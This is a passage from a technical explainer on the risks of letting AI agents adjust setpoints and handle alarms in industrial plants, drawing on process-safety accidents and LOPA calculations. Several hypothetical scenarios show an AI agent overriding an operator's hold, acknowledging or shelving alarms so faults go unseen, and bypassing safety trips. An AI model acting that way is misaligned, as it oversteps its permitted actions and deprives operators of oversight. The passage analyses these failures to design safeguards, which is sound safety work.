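Loops can also affect each other through the process. In the distillation column, changing the heat at the bottom affects the purity at the top. Engineers measure this coupling with the relative gain, which is the effect of an input when the other loop is in manual divided by its effect when the other loop is in automatic and holding its own value steady. In Rosenthal's column it is about 36. If a controller was tuned with both loops in automatic and an agent then switched the other loop to manual, the controller's output would have about 36 times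 as much effect once the column had settled. The controller's tuning could then be far too strong, even though the agent had changed nothing in the controller's own loop.

An agent and an operator often conflict because they have different goals. Suppose an operator lowers the example vessel's setpoint to 70 °C before a four-hour repair. The agent's target is still 80 °C, so it treats the lower temperature as an error. The guard blocks the agent's changes for only 30 minutes after a human change, so the agent can then start raising the setpoint while the technicians are still working. Instead of a fixed pause, the operator needs a hold that lasts until a person releases it, and the agent needs to be given the reason for the hold.

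Two automatic systems can work against each other without either breaking a rule. Suppose the hypothetical vessel also has a cooling coil with its own controller. One agent sets the heating to 80 °C and another sets the cooling to 78 °C. If the heater and the coil are equally strong, the vessel may settle at 79 °C. Each controller then detects an error of 1 °C and keeps increasing its output until both are at full power. The temperature looks normal, but the plant is wasting energy, and if the cooling water fails, the heater is already fully on. A person or a fixed rule has to check the two setpoints together, because each is reasonable on its own.

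### Integral windup

The heater in that example might not turn down promptly after the vessel passed 80 °C. The cause is integral windup, in which a controller keeps adding up error while its actuator is already at its limit. The accumulated error then holds the actuator there after it should have backed off.

An AI can cause windup by setting a temperature target the equipment can't reach. Suppose so much cold liquid is flowing into the example vessel that the heater at full power only just holds 80 °C. The integral term is then supplying the whole 100 per cent. An agent raises the setpoint to 82 °C, a single step that the guard permits. The heater is already at full power, so the error stays at 2 °C. Over two hours, this adds 240 degree-minutes to the accumulated error. With the gain of 0.5, the integral term grows by 120 percentage points, to 220 per cent.

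When the inflow stops, the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute and passes 82 °C after one minute, but the integral term alone still keeps the calculated output above 200 per cent of the heater's maximum. The controller keeps the heater fully on for another eight minutes, until the temperature has been far enough above the setpoint for long enough to bring the calculated output below 100 per cent. By then the vessel is at about 98 °C. If its heat losses stay constant, it peaks at about 103 °C, above the alarm limit. Without the agent's 2 °C increase, the peak would have been about 88 °C.

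The standard remedy, anti-windup, stops the controller from adding up error while its output is at a limit. With a simple version, the vessel in this example would have peaked at about 90 °C. Many industrial controllers have this function, but an AI that rewrites the control program could leave it out. A test that never pushes the heater to its limit wouldn't reveal the omission.

Anti-windup in the controller also doesn't protect against windup in the agent. The storeroom agent accumulated setpoint changes while the room lagged behind, much as an integral term accumulates error. This could happen without the PID loop's output reaching its limit, so the controller's anti-windup might never act. The guard's cumulative limit serves as anti-windup for the agent.

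### Operating against a limit

An optimiser may push a plant towards its limits because operation is often cheapest or fastest there. Suppose an agent's goal is to finish batches quickly, and the reaction runs faster in a hotter vessel. Over several shifts, the agent raises the vessel's temperature from 80 °C to 90 °C, the top of its permitted range, with operators accepting each new setting. The agent has broken no rule, but the higher temperature has cut the process safety time from 20 minutes to 15. Output and energy figures do not show this loss.

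A safety limit can also be set too close to the operating target. In Rosenthal's simulation, the required product purity was itself one of the safety limits, so the column had no margin even when it ran exactly as intended. At first, the safety check classified some correct starting states as violations because of rounding errors of about one part in a hundred million, until Rosenthal added a small tolerance. In a later series of 250 cases, the check intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the target lay on the limit. The check also corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, so turning it off would have been the wrong response. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the target, the limits and the checking rule together.

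Stopping an agent at a limit doesn't make it pursue the right target. Rosenthal's language model sometimes abandoned the purity specification and settled at a different value. The safety check kept the error small but did not bring the column back to specification. In a separate test, adding one line to the prompt reduced affected runs from six in ten to none. The new line fixed the cause in this case, but someone first had to find the failure and work out what to add.

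### When the plant changes and the model does not

All these predictions and limits describe the plant as it was when someone measured it. CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate, which they call model drift. If engineers fit the example vessel with a heater twice as powerful, the old gain of 5 per cent per degree will produce twice as much heat for the same error. A model trained on the old heater will predict too small a temperature rise, and an agent that relies on it will request too much power. Inspecting the AI software alone would reveal no fault, because neither the model nor the agent has changed.

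Written descriptions go out of date too. Joo and Kim turned four incidents into test questions. Operators had added the lessons from two of them to the plant's formal description when they wrote the journal entries, but nobody ever added the lessons from the other two. A plant can reduce this risk by including the AI's models, limits and descriptions in the equipment it checks after every modification, before anyone restarts the agent. Engineers overlooked two simple control loops when they modified a gas network in Massachusetts, with no AI involved.

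### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley. One person died and 22 went to hospital. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was doing routine work, replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

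The local network ran at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi) and received gas at about 75 psi through 14 regulator stations. Each station had two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and the other as a backup. Both worked as control loops. A small pipe called a sensing line connected the main to each regulator, which opened further if the pressure in the main was too low and closed if it was too high.

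At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the cast-iron main. Shortly before 16:00, a crew about half a mile away disconnected that main from the network, as its instructions required. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, both regulators opened and sent more gas into the live plastic main. The extra gas could not raise the pressure in the abandoned pipe, so the regulators kept opening until they were fully open.

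The regulators worked as designed when investigators tested them afterwards. The backup failed to protect the network because it depended on the same abandoned main as the primary regulator. Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. The network met the federal rules on overpressure protection.

Correct measurements were available elsewhere. The gas company's monitoring centre in Ohio recorded a sudden rise in pressure at 15:57, and the first high-pressure alarm sounded at 16:04, but the centre could not control the network. At 16:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators, lowered the flow and isolated them.

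The danger was also known. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, and in 2015 NiSource, the parent company, had warned its staff that a regulator would open further if its sensing line broke or lost its connection. But NiSource's notice required specialists from the department that maintained the regulators to attend only when excavation within 25 feet of a station might damage a line, and this crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. Some employees knew that the sensing lines had to move to the new main, but the work instructions did not mention the lines, and the specialist department had not taken part in the project's reviews.

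The pressure reading was accurate for the pipe it came from, but the regulators' actions no longer affected it. A wrong reading causes a limited error if it still responds to the controller's actions, but the controller can drive the equipment to its limit if the reading doesn't respond. If the thermometer in the invented vessel reads 15 °C low, the vessel gets 15 °C too hot, and the heating stops there because the reading still rises with the temperature. If the thermometer falls out of the vessel and measures the air in the room, heating the liquid has almost no effect on the reading, so the heater stays fully on until something else stops it.

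If a heater has been at full power for several minutes and the temperature reading hasn't risen, the sensor may be disconnected, so the control software should stop heating and alert the operators instead of continuing to correct the error. An agent that changes setpoints needs the same rule. Without it, an agent that adds a step whenever the measurement hasn't moved would keep going until it reached the guard's limit. The plant also needs a second sensor that the same event can't disconnect, and that sensor must be able to stop the action as well as raise an alarm.

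The accident is not evidence of how often an AI would act on a disconnected measurement, because the regulators followed a fixed rule and made no judgments, and the NTSB attributes the accident mainly to weak engineering management. An agent with access to the other pressure readings might have noticed that they contradicted the readings from Winthrop Avenue, which the regulators had no means of doing. It might also have dismissed the contradiction, as one of Joo and Kim's agents did when it blamed the plant for a setpoint that hadn't moved. An agent with write access to all 14 stations could have made the same mistake at every station, whereas the abandoned main affected the regulators at only one.

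## What goes wrong when an AI acknowledges or silences alarms

Acknowledging an alarm does not move any equipment, so a command guard that checks only setpoints, outputs and tuning would not stop an AI from doing it. But alarms exist to get operators' attention, and an AI that acknowledges or silences one too early can leave a fault running without anyone knowing.

### The states of an alarm

Many plants manage their alarms according to ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, or IEC 62682, the international standard based on it. Both define an alarm as a signal to the operator that something abnormal requires a timely response, and both define the states an alarm can be in. The table shows typical behaviour for the 100 °C alarm on the invented vessel, but colours, sounds and log formats vary between suppliers.

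| State | The vessel | The operator's screen | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 100 °C | No alarm | No new entry |
| Unacknowledged | At or above 100 °C | Horn sounds, symbol flashes | Time the alarm started |
| Acknowledged | Still too hot | Horn stops, symbol stays lit but no longer flashes | Time of the acknowledgement and the account that made it |
| Returned to normal, unacknowledged | Cooled before anyone acknowledged | Symbol shows that an alarm came and went | Time the alarm cleared |
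| Shelved | Any temperature | Alarm leaves the main list for a set time | Who shelved it and for how long |
| Suppressed by design | In a condition where the alarm means nothing, such as standing empty | A fixed rule keeps the alarm off the main list | The rule or plant condition that applied |

On many consoles, operators can also silence the horn separately, which stops the noise but leaves the symbol flashing.

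The state "returned to normal, unacknowledged" keeps short alarms visible after they clear. In the documentation of PyAutomation, a Python library for automation, an alarm in this state stays on display until an operator acknowledges that the process is back to normal. Suppose the example vessel reaches 101 °C at 03:00 and then cools on its own. The alarm symbol will still be there when the operator returns to the screen. If an AI has already acknowledged the alarm, the symbol disappears as soon as the vessel cools, and only someone who searches the log will learn of the alarm. Three such alarms in a week could be the first sign of a failing heater. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, notes that an alarm's frequency, timing and context can reveal equipment problems, which operators report to specialists.

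Alarms also have a dead band, which stops them from switching on and off repeatedly near the limit. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms that work this way. A high alarm starts when the measurement reaches the limit L and clears only when the measurement falls below L − h, where h is the width of the dead band. With a dead band of 2 °C, the hypothetical vessel's alarm starts at 100 °C and clears below 98 °C.

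### Reading the alarm list and writing to it

An AI that sorts, groups or summarises alarms only reads them, so every alarm keeps its state. Acknowledging, shelving or suppressing an alarm and changing its limit are all writes, but they differ in how much they hide from operators.

Acknowledging an alarm ends the prompt for one occurrence, while shelving it hides every occurrence for a set period. If an AI shelves the example vessel's alarm for an hour and the heater sticks fully on within the first 45 minutes, the safety instrumented system trips before the alarm can return. A changed limit stays in place until someone corrects it. If an AI raises the limit from 100 to 108 °C, the alarm sounds 14 minutes after the heater sticks instead of 10, which leaves the operator one minute before the trip instead of five. If the limit is 112 °C, the system trips before the alarm sounds. The operator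 can't spot the wrong limit from the main screen beforehand, because the alarm looks normal there until it is needed.

According to the OPC Foundation, which publishes the OPC UA communication standard, an operator shelves an alarm by calling a method on the server, while the server itself sets the suppressed state. A guard that checks only the values written to tags could therefore miss a call that shelves an alarm. An AI can also suppress an alarm without sending any alarm command. If a rule suppresses the vessel's temperature alarm whenever a status tag reads "empty", an AI that wrongly sets that tag to "empty" suppresses the alarm.

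According to OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, shelved and suppressed alarms still work and the server can still report them to connected software, but the server does not process a disabled alarm at all. A read-only assistant could therefore watch shelved alarms and remind operators when one becomes active, but it could not do this for disabled alarms.

Even a read-only AI can hide an alarm if its summary replaces the ordinary alarm list. Leaving the vessel's alarm out of the summary does not change the alarm's state, but an operator who sees only the summary is no better off than if the AI had suppressed it. The original list has to stay on the screen and keep its horn and flashing symbols.

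Some products combine reading and writing. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a system for cloud computing, filters out alerts it classifies as noise, uses a language model to summarise the rest, and refines the rules that produce noisy alerts. In a plant, summarising alerts would count as reading, while filtering them and changing the rules would need the same control as any other write.

### The vessel's alarm at minute 10

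Suppose a plant lets an AI acknowledge alarms that it considers routine, and the invented vessel's heater sticks fully on while the vessel is at 80 °C. The alarm sounds at minute 10. Past records contain dozens of harmless overshoots, so the AI classifies this as another one and acknowledges the alarm within two seconds. The horn stops before the operator, who is on the telephone, looks up. At minute 12 the operator glances at the screen and sees that the alarm symbol is lit but not flashing, which normally means that a colleague is dealing with the problem. At minute 15 the safety instrumented system cuts the heater's power at 110 °C.

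The operator had five minutes to switch off the heater and perhaps save the batch, but did not know about the fault. The trip worked, but if it had failed too, the vessel would have reached its damage temperature at minute 20. Although the AI did not heat the vessel, its acknowledgement was a safety action because it removed one of the two chances to prevent that. A plant that counts the operator's response to this alarm in its risk calculation can no longer rely on that response.

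A periodic test would not reveal the problem because this alarm system, unlike the alarm software that stalled in Ohio in 2003, delivered its alarm correctly.

If the AI works through an operator's session, the log is also misleading, because it shows the acknowledgement at minute 10 under the operator's name, as if the operator had noticed the alarm. The next shift may assume that the operator checked the heater, and an investigator may ask why the operator did nothing. Such entries would also distort studies of alarm responses such as *Managing the unexpected*, because an AI that acknowledges alarms within two seconds would make operators look far more attentive than they are.

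### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

The strongest argument for letting an AI acknowledge alarms is that during an alarm flood, they arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 treats a long-run average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

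On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The 1997 investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. If they shared the alarms equally, each had 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for a flood.

When alarms arrive every five seconds, an operator can't investigate each one, and either ignores them or acknowledges them without reading them. The record of acknowledgements then no longer shows that a person understood the alarms. Having an AI acknowledge them instead would lose little information and would give operators time to think. A rule that only people may acknowledge alarms could therefore preserve a formality when operators most need help.

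This is a good argument for helping operators in an alarm flood, but it doesn't show that the help has to include acknowledgement. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and that their displays didn't give them the overview of the process they needed. They had to find the few important alarms among hundreds. Acknowledging the rest would have stopped the flashing, but sorting the alarms could have directed attention to the important ones while leaving them all unacknowledged.

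The data that misled the operators could also have misled an AI. HSE notes that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. An AI that trusted the valve's reported position could have dismissed a correct alarm because it didn't fit that reading. If the AI had only ranked the alarm too low, an operator could still have found it flashing in the full list, but acknowledging it would have marked it as noticed.

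Part of the flood problem also has simpler remedies. An Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) summary of the accident recommends documenting the response each alarm requires and limiting the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes floods to wrong priorities and to a lack of advanced techniques such as state-based alarms, which depend on what the plant is doing. For example, a fixed rule can suppress a low-flow alarm whenever someone has deliberately stopped the pump.

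By definition, an alarm requires a response. Engineers should therefore remove any alarm that never needs one, instead of having an AI acknowledge it every night. An AI could help by searching a year of records for alarms that nobody ever acted on and proposing changes for engineers to review.

ISA (2019) notes in its magazine that alarm floods may still occur after a plant applies the standard's basic practices, because a single event can set off several alarms at about the same time. Fixed suppression rules cover the combinations that engineers foresaw. An AI's judgement could help most with the remaining floods, but these are also the hardest to test in advance.

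### How often would an AI hide a real alarm?

Before a plant lets an AI acknowledge or suppress alarms, it needs a figure for the share of real alarms that the AI would wrongly hide. There appears to be no published figure for an industrial plant, and recent studies measure other things.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents on their simulated plant in 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without the agents, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With agents whose actions went through a check, it stopped in between five and eight for three of the four language models. The agents prevented stops by changing setpoints or starting standby equipment, which deals with the cause of the alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz measured plant stops, economic performance, rejected actions and computing cost. They paused the simulated plant while the agents were deciding, which would not be possible in a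 real alarm flood.

Their results also suggest caution about using a second language model to approve the first one's decisions. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, there were 13 stops with no check, 7 with fixed admissibility rules, and 15 when a language model judged the proposed actions. These figures come from one weak model making process changes, not acknowledging alarms, but a plant that wants a check on an AI's alarm decisions would do well to start with fixed rules.

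*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes an AI that responds to alarms in a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. When an alarm starts, software sends a reasoning model the active alarms, the margin to each safety limit and the projected time until the plant reaches that limit. The model can then adjust setpoints, start engineered protective functions or procedures, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. The paper does not list acknowledging alarms among the model's actions.

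With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 runs, while the basic controllers alone failed to keep it there in 15. A fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits equally well but identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the model identified it in all 15. This is encouraging, because an AI needs a correct diagnosis to group alarms by cause. But Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run, so operators might have seen a wrong one first. In one run at low reasoning effort, the same model mistook a change in the composition of the reactants for a sticking valve, and the plant tripped. An AI that acknowledged alarms based on that diagnosis could have hidden the evidence against it.

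*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its language-model agent raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. A low rate of false alarms doesn't show that an AI can safely hide alarms, because a system that never raised any alarms would have no false ones.

*SigmaMedStat* (2026) tested software that separates true from false alarms in hospital intensive care, using 498 records. The software labelled 65 of the 158 true alarms (41 per cent) as false. It correctly labelled 288 false alarms as false. If a hospital had silenced every alarm the software labelled false, more than one in six of the silenced alarms would have been real. The study concludes that the software is not good enough to use on its own.

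An AI allowed to silence an alarm only when it is very confident could still silence many real ones. In that study, the software stated a confidence above 80 per cent in 85 of its 117 errors. Only 52 errors were false alarms labelled as true, so at least 33 of the 65 missed alarms were high-confidence mistakes. A plant's alarms differ from a heart monitor's, so the percentages would differ too. But the study attributes its misses partly to the software's tendency to choose the more common label when uncertain, and an AI trained on a plant full of nuisance alarms could learn the same tendency.

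According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), computer security teams set a limit on this error in advance, typically less than 2 per cent of real alerts, and aim to suppress as many alerts as possible within it. In a control room, 2 per cent would be a lot. An operator who receives one alarm every ten minutes gets 144 a day. If each requires a response, as the definition demands, an AI that wrongly hides 2 per cent would hide about three a day. Even if only one alarm in 20 needs a response, it would hide about one of those a week. A plant therefore has to set its limit according to what each alarm protects against.

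### Designs that keep a person informed

An AI can make an alarm flood easier to handle without acknowledging any alarms. Suppose a brief power cut stops several pumps and causes 89 alarms, and the hypothetical vessel's heater sticks at about the same time. An assistant could show the 89 as one group with the power cut as its probable cause, and list the vessel separately: "100 °C, rising 2 °C a minute, trip in 5 minutes". Every alarm stays unacknowledged until a person acknowledges it. If the assistant wrongly puts the vessel in the power-cut group, the operator can still find it by opening the group or looking at the full list. The main danger is a button that acknowledges the whole group at once, because one click would have the same effect as letting the AI acknowledge the alarms. Such a button should leave out high-priority alarms.

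A separate status can show what the AI has done. Next to the flashing symbol, the screen might display "AI: matches earlier overshoots" while the alarm remains unacknowledged. This keeps the AI's assessment separate from the record of what a person has attended to, in line with CISA's advice to give AI its own identity in logs. The wording matters because an operator may read "handled by AI" as permission to move on, even if the AI has only classified the alarm.

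Automatic expiry limits how long an AI's acknowledgement can last. If the acknowledgement expires after two minutes unless a person confirms it, the horn on the vessel sounds again at minute 12, three minutes before the trip. The period has to be shorter than the time available to respond, so a standard half-hour would be useless here. The software also has to stop the AI from acknowledging the same alarm again, or it could repeat its mistake every two minutes. Expiry works less well in an alarm flood, because hundreds of alarms that the AI acknowledged together will return together.

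The AI should not be able to acknowledge or silence some alarms. On the example vessel, these would include the 100 °C alarm, any alarm from the safety instrumented system, and any alarm that reports a fault in the AI or its data. ISA-18.2 covers alarms from safety systems, although another standard covers the design of those systems, so a plant can manage these alarms with the rest and still apply stricter rules to them. The alarm server has to enforce the restriction by rejecting these commands from the AI's account, since an instruction in a prompt can fail. The restricted group also has to stay small, because if engineers mark half of all alarms as critical, operators will face most of the next alarm flood without the AI's help.

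Critical alarms can also reach people by a second route. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a working plant that keeps a particle detector cold. Its alarm system already includes shelving and automatic acknowledgement, but critical alarms also go out immediately, day or night, by text message to a coordinator and by email to a group of experts. They also alert the laboratory's dispatch office, which has a list of specialists to telephone in order of priority. If a plant adopts this arrangement for alarms an AI can see, only a person's reply should end the calls. Otherwise, an acknowledgement on the control-room screen could silence both routes at once.

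Grouping alarms without acknowledging them gives operators most of the benefit of these designs in a flood and leaves the alarm record intact. Letting an AI temporarily acknowledge alarms is easier to justify for low-priority alarms outside a flood, where an operator can review the AI's choices later in the shift. Before allowing that, a plant can run the AI on past alarms without write access and count how many of the alarms it would have acknowledged needed a person.

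## How a wrong command becomes a major accident

A wrong setpoint or a silenced alarm rarely causes a major accident by itself, because a hazardous plant has several protection layers, each of which may stop the event. An AI is most dangerous when it can affect several of these layers at once.

### The layers on the invented vessel

Suppose the invented vessel is closed, so pressure builds as the liquid heats, and the vessel bursts at 120 °C. A relief valve opens just below that temperature and can let out vapour as fast as the heater makes it. A low wall called a bund surrounds the vessel to hold any spilled liquid.

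Ordinary control stops most disturbances, such as an inflow of cold liquid, before any alarm sounds. But if an agent sends a setpoint of 180 °C and the command guard fails to block it, the PID controller heats the vessel towards that temperature. The alarm at 100 °C then gives an operator five minutes to switch off the heater. If nobody does, the safety instrumented system cuts the power at 110 °C. If the trip fails, the pressure opens the relief valve, which needs no electricity, software or person. If the valve is stuck too, the vessel bursts, and the bund limits how far the liquid spreads.

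### Multiplying the failures

Engineers estimate how often all this would go wrong with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s. An engineer starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

$$F=f\times p_{\text{alarm}}\times p_{\text{trip}}\times p_{\text{relief}}$$

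Here f is the number of demands a year and F is the number of accidents a year. A demand is an event that the layers have to stop. The bund does not appear because it can't prevent the vessel from bursting.

All the values for the example vessel are invented. Suppose its control system fails dangerously once in ten years on average. The operator fails to respond to the alarm in one case out of ten, so the trip has to act once in 100 years. The trip fails once in 100 demands, so the relief valve has to act once in 10,000 years. The valve also fails once in 100 demands, so the vessel bursts once in a million years. A company with 1,000 such vessels would expect one burst per thousand years.

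Now suppose an AI's commands cause one demand a year, and the AI also acknowledges the alarm before anyone looks up.

| Case | Demands a year | Alarm fails | Trip fails | Relief fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| AI causes demands and acknowledges the alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| AI also bypasses the trip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |

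The more frequent demands make the accident ten times as likely, and losing the operator's response multiplies the risk by another ten. Bypassing the trip multiplies it by another 100. With 1,000 vessels, the company would now expect ten accidents a year, although every trip and relief valve is as reliable as before.

The table treats the AI as the only new cause, but the ordinary control failures continue, and the AI acknowledges their alarms too. Including them raises the total to 1.1 demands a year and the accident rate to about one in 9,000 years. The difference is small here, but leaving causes out can matter. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through a fictional fuel tank with five causes of overfilling. Based on the worst cause alone, the tank needed an extra safety system that fails at most once in about 60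 demands. With all five causes included, the limit was once in about 220 demands, which puts the system in a stricter class. A plant that assesses its AI separately from the other causes of overheating could likewise underestimate the protection it needs.

The multiplication is also valid only if demands are rare. If the vessel's trip breaks once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, a broken trip goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The trip is therefore out of action 1 per cent of the time, which gives the 0.01 in the table. If the AI caused ten demands a year, multiplying would give one failure to act every ten years. That is too often for a trip that breaks once in 50 years, provided technicians repair it after the first failure. HSE guidance therefore uses a probability of failure only for protective systems that have to act no more than once a year, and a failure rate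 per hour for the rest. A trip reaches that limit if the AI causes one demand a year.

### What independence requires

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the failure of one layer doesn't make the next more likely to fail. Suppose residue in the invented vessel can coat the safety thermometer and clog the relief valve, and that it disables both in one of every 1,000 demands. Multiplying gives one failure of both layers per 10,000 demands, but the residue raises that to about 11. Ordinary control failures alone would then burst the vessel about once in 90,000 years instead of once in a million.

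Putting two layers in separate boxes is therefore not enough to make them independent. In a 2025 Kenexis podcast, the consultancy's president Ed Marszal, a long-standing contributor to the US committee on safety instrumented systems, reads out and explains the relevant clauses of IEC 61511. The standard's notes list parts that two layers might share, including processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. A standby controller doesn't count as independent of the main one, because the two share components and may share undetected faults. In Ohio in 2003, for example, the stalled alarm program was still stalled after it moved to the backup server.

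HSE also lists shared power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff as things that can make several layers fail together. It recommends using different technologies for different layers, because identical devices can fail for the same reason.

An AI can itself become a part that several layers of protection share. If one agent can write setpoints, acknowledge alarms and use the bypass tools, a single misreading of the plant can lead it to disable the controller, the alarm and the trip, even if each has its own sensor and wiring. Splitting the work among three agents would help only partly if all three use the same model and read the same misleading journal note.

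### The limits in IEC 61511

The standard also limits how reliable a plant may assume its ordinary control system to be. When the control system is a cause of accidents, the plant must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, unless it builds the system to the requirements for safety systems. The rate of 0.1 a year for the example vessel is just within this limit. When the control system acts as a protection layer, the plant may assume that it reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1.

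Marszal explains that the number of such layers is also limited. If the control system caused the demand, the plant may count one further layer in that system. If something else caused it, such as a failed pump, the plant may count two. He supports this limit with calculations showing that two layers that share only a processor can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but that adding a third would not raise the factor to 1,000, because a failure of the shared processor can disable all three.

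The hypothetical vessel's alarm runs in the control system and uses up the whole allowance. A command guard in the same system would be a second layer, so the plant could take credit for only one of them. The clauses that Marszal reads out don't mention AI, but it would be cautious to treat a command that an AI sends through the control system as a failure of that system.

The alarm counts as protection against only some causes. It uses the same thermometer as the controller, so it won't sound if that thermometer reads too low. Chambers applies the same reasoning to the fuel tank, giving the high-level alarm a failure probability of 0.1 when the ship delivers too much fuel, but 1, meaning no credit, when the gauge fails.

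A dependence between safeguards can be easy to miss, even in a careful analysis. Chambers's example assigns a 0.1 probability of failure both to a field operator who checks the level independently and to the automatic trip. But the operator stops the filling by activating that same trip, so the operator's check helps if the trip's sensor has failed but not if its valve is stuck.

A supplier might claim that its AI will cause a dangerous demand only once in 100 years. That rate is about one-ninth of the lowest rate the standard allows a plant to assume for an ordinary control system, so the supplier would need the kind of evidence expected for a safety system. HSE regards direct process control by a learning system as novel and expects an assessment of the risks.

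### Buncefield, 2005

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which did not involve AI, shows that protection layers can be far less reliable than assumed. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the major-hazard regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, a tank was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. A gauge sent the tank's level to a screen in the control room, and three alarms there depended on the same gauge. A separate high-level switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves if the tank became too full.

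At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The screen showed a constant level, below all three alarm limits, while the tank kept filling. The supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, so nothing prompted them to act. The switch did not work either, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

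The three alarms were no more reliable than the gauge they shared. The switch had its own sensor, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in a position that disabled the switch.

The switch and the gauge were separate pieces of equipment, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 times a year. Chambers uses 0.1 dangerous failures a year for a gauge of this kind. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the 14 failures did not threaten to overfill the tank. However, nobody could have worked out a realistic figure from the depot's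 own records, because supervisors logged only some of the failures. The operations manager didn't know how often they happened. Each device's weakness also increased the reliance on the other. A LOPA that gave the switch a failure probability of 0.01 would have wrongly assumed that the switch worked.

Containment, which was supposed to limit the effects of an accident, also failed. The joints in several bunds lacked fire-resistant seals, so the fire damaged them and let fuel and firefighting water leak out.

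Software could have caught the stuck gauge, because its reading stayed constant while fuel was flowing in. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm on such a mismatch. The installed version could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual one, according to an account from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but nobody seems to have set this up correctly for the tank that night. An AI assistant might also have spotted the mismatch if it had the data. The supervisors could not see the flow in this pipeline and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

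The report also found that all control-room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm limits. This seems to have played no part in the explosion, but an AI running in one of their sessions would have had the same access.

HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records that, after the accident, investigators recommended that fuel depots use a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and commonly agreed methods to assess how reliable that system needs to be. LOPA became the recommended method for this assessment.

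### Triton, 2017

People disabled a safety device at Buncefield by mistake, but in 2017 attackers deliberately interfered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the business network through the control network to the safety system. There they installed Triton, malware designed to make safety controllers stop working or work unsafely. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

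Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. The investigation uncovered the attack. The discovery was partly luck, because without those bugs the malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

The Triton attack involved no AI, but it shows that a safety system is independent only if whoever controls the rest of the plant can't also reach it. An AI agent with maintenance rights might not need to attack the safety system, because it could use the same bypass function that technicians routinely use to test or repair trips. CISA and its partners name safety-process bypasses as one of the significant risks of bringing AI into operational technology.

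The table assumes that the AI has bypassed the trip every time a demand occurs, but even occasional bypassing raises the risk. If the AI has bypassed the trip in only 5 demands out of 100, the trip fails in about 6 out of 100 instead of 1. With the alarm already acknowledged, the vessel would burst about once in 1,700 years instead of once in 10,000.

The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and to send data out of them only through a one-way gateway. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software. An AI can't turn the key itself, but the switch gives no protection if a technician forgets to turn it back. The FBI therefore also recommends an alarm that stays on the operators' screen while the key is in the "program" position. An AI shouldn't be able to acknowledge that alarm.

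### A wrong action with a false display

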